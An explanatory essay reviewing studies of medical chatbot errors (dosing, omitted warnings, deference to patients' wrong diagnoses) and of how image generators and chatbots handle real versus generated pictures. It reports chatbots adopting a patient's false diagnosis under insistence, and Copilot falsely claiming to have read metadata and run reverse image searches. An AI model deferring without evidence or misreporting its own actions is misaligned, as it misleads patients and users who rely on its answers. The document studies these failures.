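Missing knowledge is the obvious explanation for a bad medical answer only when the chatbot gets a fact wrong, such as a dose. A chatbot can also accept a patient's mistaken diagnosis, or give advice that suits most people but leaves out the warning or question that matters for this patient. It can even give a sound answer to a problem that the patient has described badly.

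Draelos and colleagues tested four chatbots in late 2024 with 222 questions of the kind that people type into search engines, such as "Why is my stomach swollen and hard?" They entered each question into the chatbots' public websites without further instructions. Physicians then graded all 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They judged 5.0% of Claude's answers unsafe, 13.1% of Llama's and 13.5% of GPT-4o's. They called an answer problematic if it was worse than what a specialist would write, and the share of such answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. Only one physician graded the answers to each question, and no physicians answered the questions for comparison.

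All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 of the questions, and all four failed on nine. On the other 133, the same physician judged that at least one chatbot succeeded and at least one failed. Developers in 2024 therefore usually had access to the information needed for a good answer, but a chatbot that failed may not have learned it.

### Wrong doses and a disease that doesn't exist

Drugs are hard to dose for patients with failing kidneys because the right dose depends on how fast the body, or the machine that replaces the kidneys, removes the drug. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of six chatbots for antibiotic doses for three imaginary patients of this kind. Six investigators entered the same prompts between July and September 2025 and compared the answers with doses they had agreed on beforehand from the literature. Agreement averaged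 63%. It was 94.3% for OpenEvidence, a chatbot trained on medical literature, 50% for ChatGPT and 27.9% for Google's Gemini.

Each chatbot's doses also varied when the same investigator entered a prompt three times. ChatGPT's highest daily dose exceeded its lowest by 469% on average, and OpenEvidence's by 50%. The statistical view predicts scattered answers like these when a model has little relevant information, and published guidance for such patients is scarce. OpenEvidence's better results also suggest that knowledge of the relevant papers matters.

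One of Claude's errors is harder to explain by missing knowledge, because the model had suitable equations but made mistakes in using them. For a 10 kg toddler, Claude correctly calculated how fast the machine would clear the antibiotic meropenem, but then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day, at most half of the 800 to 1,200 mg that the literature supports. It also overstated its own dose tenfold when converting it to milligrams per kilogram per hour.

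Wrong doses alone can't establish that language models have no internal representation of physiology. Hambrick and colleagues say the models have none, but they didn't examine any model's internals. Experts also disagree about the right doses. Claude's answers agreed with the investigators' reading of the literature 69.3% of the time, but with LexiComp, a drug reference common in hospitals, only 27.7% of the time.

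In a larger study, *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) gave four chatbots the medication lists of 100 real elderly patients leaving hospital and asked whether the doses suited their kidney function. They scored 1,600 answers from October 2024 for correctness, completeness and use of sources. For three of the four chatbots, the scores fell as kidney function got worse. The potential harm they identified was mild on average.

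Barbonus and colleagues describe the answers as highly reproducible, but this does not necessarily contradict the kidney failure test. They compared overall scores recorded eight days apart, whereas Hambrick and colleagues compared the doses themselves. A chatbot's overall score can stay the same while its individual answers change.

Leaflets and textbooks state the limits for common painkillers many times, yet GPT-5.6-terra's most common answer was wrong for nearly half of the questions in the painkiller test. A shortage of text can't easily explain this. More probably, the model failed to apply known limits to a particular person's doses and times.

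A chatbot can also get a fact wrong because it relies on a bad source. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints. The name of the preprints' lead author translates as "lying loser", and at least one preprint stated that the whole paper was made up. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania an "intriguing and relatively rare condition" by April, and Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some answers mentioned the condition when the user had asked only about discoloured eyelids.

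The short delay suggests that the chatbots found the texts by searching the web rather than learning them in training. If so, searching made their answers worse by supplying a false claim, even though it came with plain signs that it was false. Some scientists also missed these signs and cited the preprints.

### A patient who brings the wrong diagnosis

Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, had a form of leukaemia that often develops slowly. In August 2024 his oncologist told him it was time to start treatment. Riley came to the next appointment convinced that he had a rare complication, Richter's transformation, and that the treatment would make it worse. He refused treatment based on a report from Perplexity, an AI search engine. The oncologist found no sign of the complication in his blood tests or scans.

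According to The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, Riley's son sent the report to two of the researchers it cited. One didn't recognise the summary of his work and thought some percentages were made up. Both urged Riley to listen to his oncologist. When Riley finally agreed to treatment, he was too frail to continue with it, and he died in December 2025.

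Riley's son doesn't think AI killed his father, because Riley distrusted doctors and might have refused treatment anyway. The Star doesn't say whether Riley or a chatbot first suggested the complication. The case is therefore better evidence that a chatbot can strengthen a false belief than that it can create one. Riley knew that chatbots make mistakes, and he often read the papers they cited, but as a layman he could not easily tell that the papers didn't support the report.

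Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, begin with Riley's story and then measure how easily a patient's belief changes a model's diagnosis. They rewrote 1,391 medical cases as if the patient were describing the symptoms. Nine models each read a case and listed their five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient, played by another model, then insisted on one wrong diagnosis for three turns. The patient mentioned no new symptoms, so the models had no medical reason to move towards that diagnosis.

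On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis as their first choice in 23.2% of conversations. The rate was 32.1% when the diagnosis was wrong but close to the right one, and reached 43.0% when the patient claimed to have a rare disease and a history of being dismissed by doctors. The table shows how often three of the models adopted a close but wrong diagnosis, or a disease the researchers had made up, and how often their first choice changed at all. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna powered the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT at the time, and Gemma-3-27B is an older open model from Google.

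| Model | Adopted a close but wrong diagnosis | Adopted an invented disease | Changed its first choice when the patient suggested a close diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% | 0% | not given here |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.7% | 2.8% | 41.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | not given here | 50.0% | 79.2% |

The two newer models therefore almost always recognise an invented disease, but a plausible wrong diagnosis still sways them. Four of the seven open models adopted an invented disease more often than a real one unrelated to the symptoms, possibly because they had learned facts that count against the real disease but none that count against the invented one.

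In some of these changes, the model gave up a correct answer. Gemma's first diagnosis was correct, for example, but it switched to the nonexistent "Vorliera syndrome" after one turn from the patient. Other changes may be harmless. Many of the cases are so hard that o3, a strong OpenAI model of 2025, identified only 51.1% of the diagnoses in that set, and a model that swaps one doubtful guess for another loses little. A patient who only expressed doubt changed the model's first choice more often than most patients who named a disease. That could be deference or low confidence in the original diagnosis. If models mostly changed wrong diagnoses, low confidence would be the better explanation.

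Medical training helped, so knowledge protects a model to some extent. But MedGemma, which Google made by training Gemma further on medical material, still changed its first choice in 48.3% of the conversations about a close diagnosis and adopted an invented disease in 26.2%.

A chatbot can accept a patient's self-diagnosis even when the patient doesn't insist on it. When Draelos and colleagues asked how to treat pregnancy sciatica, GPT-4o took the diagnosis as correct and didn't mention that back pain can be a sign of early labour. An audit in BMJ Open found 49.6% of 250 chatbot answers problematic, a higher rate than for any chatbot in the physicians' test. But the audit used leading questions and models from February 2025, so the figure measures how often those chatbots gave problematic answers to questions that invite them, not how often they misled ordinary patients.

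False claims are harder to catch when they are written in professional language. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health, in which Omar and colleagues ran 3.4 million prompts on 20 models. The prompts used real hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 clinician-approved scenarios. The models' safeguards couldn't reliably separate true claims from fabricated ones in familiar clinical wording. This fits the indifference view's claim that models accept a statement based on how plausible it is, at least when nothing stronger counts against it.

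### Warnings and questions left out

A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had used sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

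Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, who described the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms of use, which tell people not to rely on its products as their only source of factual information (*Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*).

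Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so ChatGPT may not have told the man anything false. Asking the same model whether sodium bromide is safe to eat would help show whether it lacked that knowledge or failed to mention it. Without the original conversation, nobody can be sure what it left out.

In the physicians' test, the chatbots' most common fault was not asking the patient a necessary question. When a parent asked about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o advised calling a paediatrician and watching the child. It didn't check that the object was a penny and not a button battery, which a doctor would have to remove urgently. All four chatbots failed when a pregnant woman asked what to do about bleeding, because the answer depends on how far along the pregnancy is.

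Several answers recommended water for a child with constipation or a cough, which is reasonable for an older child but can kill a young baby. Draelos and colleagues suggest that the chatbots were unaware of the danger, although the researchers didn't ask the chatbots about it directly. Omissions seem to be a different problem from false statements, because they varied much less between chatbots. Llama's answers contained false, outdated or otherwise problematic content more than three times as often as Claude's, but all four chatbots left important information out of 18% to 22% of their answers.

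A randomised experiment by Google gives stronger evidence that knowledge isn't the main obstacle. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) let 13,917 Fitbit app users describe their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. The basic version, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, had only one instruction, to keep to health topics, so users decided what to tell it. The other four had instructions to interview the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Some asked the standard questions that medical students learn, and others chose their own.

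The interviewing versions were 27.57% more accurate on average. The versions with standard questions included the right diagnosis among their first five in 77.51% of cases, compared with 72.07% for the versions that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The instructions told the model to collect more information but didn't teach it any medicine, so a developer can prevent some wrong answers just by changing when the model answers.

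### What users get from a model that has the answer

Interviewing matters because patients often don't know which symptoms are important. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much is lost when people consult a model. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

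Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models. People using the models chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

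The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of the conversations, or about 69% on average. The rate fell by about 26 percentage points because the models didn't name conditions they could name when given the full scenario. It fell by at least another 34 points, more than half of the total drop, because users didn't include a relevant condition in their final answer even though the model had mentioned one.

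The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct, so users weren't simply ignoring good advice. A user who didn't already know the answer had to pick it out from the list, and users' final choices were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. But incomplete descriptions don't explain every wrong answer. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, yet one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

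The figure of 94.9% also overstates the models' ability. A response counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favours long lists. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the right kind of care only 56.3% of the time. Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99.2% of cases but chose the right care in 48.8%, so it often misjudged how urgent a case was even when it had named a relevant condition.

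Simulated patients gave misleading results when they replaced the human participants. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard. Results from the simulated patients that Manoranjan and colleagues used may also be misleading, because real patients may argue less persistently, or may persuade a model by describing their symptoms selectively.

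### Old models and current ones

Most of these results describe models that developers have since replaced. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published them in February 2026. *When Technology Outruns Science* found that 97% of the 2026 publications it could check appeared after the developer had released a successor to the newest model tested. It also cites a count of 5,343 medical papers, in which the newest model was typically 14.2 months old and had been superseded in 94% of cases.

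Faster peer review would not solve the problem. Of the journal articles that appeared after a successor's release, 80.6% were already out of date in this sense when the journal received them. An extreme example is *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, which appeared in November 2025 and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude-2 and Llama-2. Clinicians found life-threatening recommendations in 16.3% to 57.1% of the drug regimens that these models produced for intensive care patients. These results are weak evidence of what a hospital could expect from a model released in 2026.

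However, a newer model doesn't automatically make an old finding false. Newer models have probably learned more drug facts, so published error rates for those facts should go out of date quickly. Bean and colleagues' result depends partly on what patients say and which suggestions they remember, and a more knowledgeable model doesn't necessarily change either. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users will benefit.

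Benchmarks can test each new model quickly, but they miss much of what goes wrong. Draelos and colleagues point out that OpenAI's HealthBench takes off points for unsafe advice only if clinicians have listed that advice in advance for the question. A model therefore loses no points for a dangerous suggestion that nobody foresaw. Examination questions have a similar weakness. In several of Bean and colleagues' comparisons, a model scored above 80% on examination questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

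Some comparisons favour chatbots over clinicians. In the Fitbit study, clinicians read the same conversations as SymptomAI and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. Other clinicians, who didn't know who had written which list, then compared the lists with the diagnosis the user reported receiving from a health professional. SymptomAI's lists were more likely to include that diagnosis, with an odds ratio of 2.56. Before seeing the reported diagnosis, the raters ranked SymptomAI's list first of three in more than half of the 517 cases.

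Breda and colleagues showed that a chatbot can outperform clinicians at interpreting a written conversation, even one with a real person about real symptoms. They did not compare the chatbot with an ordinary medical appointment, because the clinicians couldn't examine the patients or ask them questions. They also didn't test whether users acted sensibly on what they learned.

### Which errors better calibration would prevent

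The calibration account covers cases where a model gives a rare dose it is unsure of well, since the model should say it is unsure or decline to give one. The account also applies when a patient insists on a false diagnosis, because a model's confidence shouldn't change when the patient repeats a belief without new evidence. But a test that measures confidence only in the first answer would miss this problem, because a model could be perfectly calibrated in that answer and still accept the false diagnosis when the patient repeats it.

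Omissions are harder to explain this way. Suppose a parent asks about a constipated child, and one in ten parents who ask this has a baby under six months old. Advice to offer water is suitable for the other 90%. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, as under Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 75%, giving the advice earns an average of 0.9 − 3 × 0.1, or 0.6 points. A calibrated model would therefore give the advice, and one family in ten would receive a dangerous answer.

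With a threshold of 99%, a wrong answer loses 99 points and the same advice loses 9 points on average, so the model should ask the child's age first. Better calibration can keep the model from skipping that question only if the score reflects how much harm a mistake could do, and if the model judges whether the advice is safe for the person asking, not just whether it is generally true. Calibration helps even less when a user reads the right diagnosis in a chatbot's answer and then chooses another.

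Patients also can't tell from a chatbot's tone when to be careful. In the kidney failure test, Claude and Copilot each agreed with the literature 69.3% of the time. Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its answers, Copilot in only one, and ChatGPT, which agreed with the literature half the time, in none. Claude's approach was more honest than Copilot's, but its warnings couldn't help a doctor find the wrong answers because they came with every answer.

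Laypeople may not notice the differences in quality that physicians see. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patient-style questions. The physicians flagged hallucinations in fewer than 1% of each chatbot's answers, but their ratings for accuracy, completeness and potential harm differed clearly between chatbots. The laypeople rated all three favourably and similarly. They also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate and complete.

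## What makes a generated photograph false, and can chatbots tell?

A generated picture of protesters outside the Eiffel Tower misleads only when someone presents it as a photograph of an event. Until then, it contains no claim that could be false, unlike a chatbot's medical answer.

### From noise to a picture

Most image generators of the past few years are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel published the standard version in 2020. During training, the program takes a real picture and mixes random noise into it:

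x_t = √a_t × x₀ + √(1 − a_t) × ε.

Here x₀ is the picture as a list of numbers, ε is the noise, and a_t is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the step t rises. When a_t is close to 1 the picture is almost intact, and when it is close to 0 little but noise remains. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the step number and (in later systems) the picture's caption c, and predicts the noise. Training reduces

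L = E[‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t, c)‖²],

the average squared difference between the real noise and the prediction ε̂.

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, a_t is 0.25 and the noise is 1, the noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.87 × 1, or 1.27. If the network predicts noise of 1.1, the squared error is 0.01, and removing the predicted noise gives a brightness of about 0.63. One pixel isn't enough for a good prediction, so the network also uses the surrounding pixels and the caption, which indicate what the picture probably looked like before the program added noise.

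To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and gives the network the user's prompt in place of the caption. The network predicts the noise, the program subtracts part of it, and the two steps repeat, often dozens of times, until a clean picture is left. The rough layout appears first and the details later. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Many systems also run the network without the prompt at each step and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions, which makes the picture fit the prompt more closely.

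Newer systems join this process to a language model in several ways. With DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, ChatGPT rewrote the user's prompt in more detail before passing it to the image model. GPT-4o, which began producing pictures in 2025, generates them piece by piece, much as it does text. BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance, combines text prediction and noise removal in one network. Google's Nano Banana Pro can run a Google search before generating a picture.

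The training formula rewards likeness to real pictures. The best prediction is an average of all the pictures that the noisy picture could have come from, weighted by how common such pictures are with that caption. A news photograph and a film still with the same caption therefore influence the prediction in the same way. The loss does not depend on whether protesters ever gathered at the Eiffel Tower with fireworks and flags, as long as the training collection contains towers, crowds, fireworks and flags.

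Some facts do affect the result. A model draws the tower with four legs because thousands of photographs show it with four. If the tower had been built with three, the photographs would have shown three, and the model would probably have learned to draw three. A diffusion model can therefore track what a kind of thing generally looks like. Its picture of a particular event, however, depends on the prompt, the training pictures and the starting noise.

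### When a picture is false

The philosopher Kendall Walton argued in 1984 that a photograph depends on the scene in front of the camera, whatever the photographer believes, whereas a painting depends on the painter's beliefs. If no crowd had been there, the photograph would not have shown one, but a painter who wrongly believed there was a crowd could still have painted it. In Nozick's terms, the photograph is sensitive to the scene. A generated picture looks like a photograph but lacks this sensitivity, because the same prompt and starting noise produce the same picture whether or not the crowd existed.

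A generated photograph becomes part of a false claim when someone adds a caption such as "Paris last night", or posts it where people will take it for a record. The image alone isn't false, since it could also be a film designer's sketch or a joke.

A generated picture can be accurate. In *EviScene*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 10,174 pictures and asked whether the situation shown in each has factual support, regardless of how the picture was made. Generated pictures of documented situations count as supported. Real images can also support a falsehood. When Full Fact asked chatbots about viral claims in 2026, Grok mistook genuine footage of a fire in Glasgow for the result of an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

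In most deliberate fakes, the image model does what its user wants. In 2025 a web developer in the Philippines used Nano Banana, Google's image generator, to make a picture of Elizaldy Co in Portugal. Co, a former lawmaker, had been charged in a corruption case, and his whereabouts were unknown. According to *AI's blind spot*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Star, the developer said he had made the picture "for fun", and it got more than a million views. The model had followed its user's request, so the picture isn't a hallucination in the way that an invented reference is. The false claim came from the people who shared it as real.

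### Errors that nobody asked for

Image models also make mistakes that their users don't want. In February 2024 the journal *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* retracted a paper with figures made by the image generator Midjourney, including one of a rat with impossibly large genitals and meaningless labels. That month Google also stopped Gemini from making pictures of people after it had drawn Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. Missing knowledge may explain the rat, but the soldiers resulted from how Google chose to tune the system.

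*Evaluating image hallucination in text-to-image generation with question-answering* (Lim, Choi and Shim, 2025) tested five image generators for factual errors, using prompts about science and history. A second model answered factual questions about each picture, and a wrong answer counted against the generator. The generators often got the facts wrong. The scores agreed closely with human judgements (rank correlation 0.95).

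*WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 prompts that require a model to work out what to draw. For "Einstein's favourite musical instrument", for example, it should draw a violin. On a scale from 0 to 1, the diffusion model FLUX.1-dev scored 0.50 and GPT-4o scored 0.80. The comparison is rough, because the score includes some credit for realism and beauty, and GPT-4o graded all the images, including its own.

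Automatic graders may miss factual errors. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) found that the best commercial models beat the best individual human expert at telling real pictures from generated ones, but did less well on questions that required knowledge of the world.

The most informative result comes from BAGEL. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* that it scored 0.52 on the *WISE* prompts when it drew straight away and 0.70 when it first reasoned in words. This fits the partial-tracking view. The model had the same training in both cases, so it must have had some of the relevant knowledge all along, but that knowledge affected the picture only after the model had written it out.

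For pictures of particular events, "indifferent to truth" describes a generator better than "miscalibrated" does. Calibration compares confidence with success, but a finished picture includes no measure of confidence and can't easily show that part of it is a guess. A writer who doesn't know what a medieval mayor looked like can leave out his face, but a generated portrait needs one, and the model draws it as sharply as a face that appeared in thousands of its training photographs. A generator can be indifferent to truth without the ulterior motive that Routledge finds in Frankfurt's bullshitter, though the person who writes the caption may have one.

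### Chatbots as picture checkers

Whether a picture is a real photograph is a factual question, so asking a chatbot about it tests whether the chatbot's answers track the truth. When Filipinos asked Google's AI Mode about the picture of Co, it identified the picture as authentic. The Star describes a second case, in which Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot identified a picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir as real. AFP found that Gemini had generated that picture.

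Making a picture doesn't change a model's weights, and a chatbot has no memory of the pictures its maker's generator has produced for other people, so it may not recognise them. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested six models on 50 real portraits and 350 generated ones from seven generators. The models were not significantly better at judging pictures from their own model family. On portraits from Gemini 3, their accuracy averaged 50.4%, about the same as guessing.

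In a second test, the models were given a real portrait and a generated one in random order and had to pick the fake. When the fake came from Gemini 3, the older Gemini 2.5 picked correctly in only 21.3% of cases. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so Gemini 2.5 was evidently responding to a difference between the portraits but misclassifying them, perhaps because the generated ones had more of the features it associates with good photographs.

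Chatbots also make mistakes about real news photographs. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten pictures by professional photojournalists. Only 14 of 280 answers had the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5, the newest model, did best but identified all three only slightly more than a quarter of the time. When the researchers asked whether the photographs were real, every chatbot called at least one AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so for six.

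Many of the errors came from how the chatbots searched. Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for the description, whereas an ordinary reverse image search turns the picture into a digital fingerprint and looks for the same picture elsewhere. The description "Photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both a house in Morocco after an earthquake and a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, and o4-mini-high confused the two. Grok attributed a photograph of the Valencia floods to Venice because someone in it was wearing a "Venice Beach" shirt.

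Given a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot claimed to have read the file's metadata, run three reverse image searches and consulted US copyright records. It concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The uploaded screenshot contained no such metadata. A user who can't see which tools a chatbot has used may find such an answer more convincing than an honest "I don't know".

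*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, January 2026) reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard made 20 videos of false news stories with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and removed the visible watermarks with a free tool. It then asked three chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 95% of its answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. With the watermarks in place, the failure rates were 30% for Grok, 7.5% for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini. Grok mistook one watermark for the logo of "Sora News", a broadcaster that doesn't exist.

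These figures include refusals, which would have been reasonable answers. Every video in the test was fake, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have got a perfect score. The test shows that the chatbots missed fakes, but not how well they could tell fakes from real videos.

The tests do give good evidence that the chatbots fail to abstain. An OpenAI spokesman told Chomnalez and Marchl that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated". ChatGPT stated this in only 2.5% of the tests, while Gemini stated its own limits in 10% and Grok in 13%. Developers could have reduced the false answers by training the models to say that they couldn't check, even without making them better at recognising generated videos.

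From February 2026, Full Fact asked several chatbots about claims it was checking and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models accepted as real a generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, calling real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated. The charity doesn't give the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown. Google objected that the models were out of date and that Full Fact had reached them through a developer channel. OpenAI pointed out that the chatbots had received links to posts instead of the pictures or videos.

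Full Fact asked the chatbots again after publishing its articles. All those that had been wrong about the plane window now answered correctly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire AI-generated. Published checks can therefore give chatbots what Reynolds calls live answerability, a way for new information to change what they state. However, a person has to do the checking first, and a chatbot can still give the wrong answer afterwards.

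### Recognising a fake and calling it one

Newer models are better at recognising generated faces. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, showed 19 models 66 real portraits and 132 generated versions of them, one at a time. They had already tested 1,667 adults on portraits from the same collection. The best of the 14 models tested in June 2026 matched people in their twenties, who were right 88.5% of the time. A month later, OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, with real and generated pictures given equal weight.

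Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 generated portraits but also called 15 of the 66 real ones AI. To separate how well a model tells the two kinds apart from how readily it answers "AI", Kim and colleagues used two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

H is the share of generated pictures that the model labels "AI", and F is the share of real pictures that it labels "AI". The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling generated pictures from real ones. A negative c means it leans towards answering "AI", and a positive c means it leans towards "real".

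| | Discrimination (d′) | Leaning (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.41 | −0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.13 | +0.44 |
| Adults in their twenties | 2.33 | about 0 |

Claude Fable 5 told real and generated faces apart better than the young adults did, but its tendency to label real photographs as generated lowered its score to 88.6%, about the same as theirs.

This leaning matters more when fakes are rare. Suppose a user checks 1,000 portraits and 50 are fake. At the rates in the test, Claude Fable 5 would catch all 50 but also flag about 216 real ones, so a flagged portrait would have only a 19% chance of being fake. GPT-5.6 Sol would miss about six fakes and flag about 14 real portraits, so a portrait it flagged would have a 75% chance of being fake. A developer might reduce the false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the model answers "AI", since it already distinguishes real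 portraits from fakes well.

Kim and colleagues' title also uses "calibration" to mean this lack of balance. The July models did well at calibration in the usual sense, which is matching confidence to accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points too low. GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, and Claude Fable 5 was 9.3 points more confident. Most of the June models were overconfident, some by more than 20 points, and were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

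For chatbots that judge pictures, "miscalibrated" is the better description, at least of the older models. Complete indifference to truth can't explain why the best models' verdicts depend so strongly on whether a portrait is real. Their remaining problems are mainly where they set the threshold between the two answers and how steadily they apply it. When Kim and colleagues changed the four labelled examples that came before the test, about a quarter of the verdicts changed at least once, averaged over the 19 models. Some of this was random variation between runs. Claude Fable 5 was the steadiest, with 11.4% of its verdicts changing.

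The reasons models give are less trustworthy than their verdicts. Kim and colleagues collected 3,738 one-sentence explanations. When models described a generated face as too smooth, they were right 24.4 percentage points more often than usual. When they said the same of a real face, they were right 77.6 points less often. Mentioning smoothness mostly reflected which answer the model had chosen, though "AI" verdicts that mentioned it were right somewhat more often than those that didn't. None of the explanations expressed uncertainty or called the answer a guess, whereas 49.1% of the people said they relied partly on intuition. An explanation can therefore look like bullshit even when the verdict it accompanies tracks the truth.

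The portrait test was easier than checking a news picture. Its generated faces date from July 2025 and had been online since that August, so the newest models may have seen them in training. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults recognised 71% of pictures from early versions of Midjourney but only 54% from models released since 2025. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that existing automatic detectors also performed worse on pictures from two new generators, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2.

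*Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) presents a detector that needs no training on generated pictures. It uses a concept of "AI-generated" that models for pictures and text learn during pretraining. The detector beat detectors trained on generated pictures across 24 sets of pictures, which suggests that such models can represent a picture's origin without being taught to report it. It too did less well on pictures from the newest generators.

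Even a perfect detector of generated pictures couldn't establish whether the pictured event happened. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested eleven models on this harder question, using 1,527 pictures. From the picture alone, the models' verdicts were 60% to 76% accurate, with supported and unsupported scenes weighted equally. But they gave both the right verdict and sufficient reasons for it in only 2% to 9% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 96.5% of the unsupported scenes, but also most of the supported ones.

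With search tools, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose only from 75.9% to 78.1%, but the share of cases in which it gave both the right verdict and sufficient reasons rose from 3.7% to 50.5%. Without search, it must have based most of its right verdicts on a general impression of the picture or on facts it didn't state. The low figures without search partly reflect the set-up, because a model without search can cite only what it remembers. But even with search, the agents gave sufficient evidence in only 33% to 52% of cases, and another language model did the grading.

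Specialised detectors can also label real photographs as AI-generated. NewsGuard ran 15 real photographs related to the war with Iran through five commercial tools. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports that ten of the 75 verdicts were "AI-generated", six of them from ScamAI. Sightengine flagged none of the real photographs, but it detected only five of 15 photographs that NewsGuard had altered with AI to change their meaning. The tool AI or Not detected all 15 and wrongly flagged one real photograph.

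After false rumours that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died in a missile strike, he posted a video of himself in a café. The detector Hive gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, apparently because someone had slightly blurred the background. Hive may have detected a real edit, but social media users cited its result as proof that Netanyahu was dead.

### Marks of origin

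Developers can have a generator mark each picture it makes, so that people don't have to guess from its appearance whether it was generated. One kind of mark is signed metadata, which follows an open standard called C2PA. The generator attaches a record to the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. The other kind is a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, which changes the pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a detector can find.

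These marks establish where a file came from. In an example OpenAI gives to developers, the result of a check lists the issuer of the signed record, the model that made the picture and the time it was made, but not what the picture shows.

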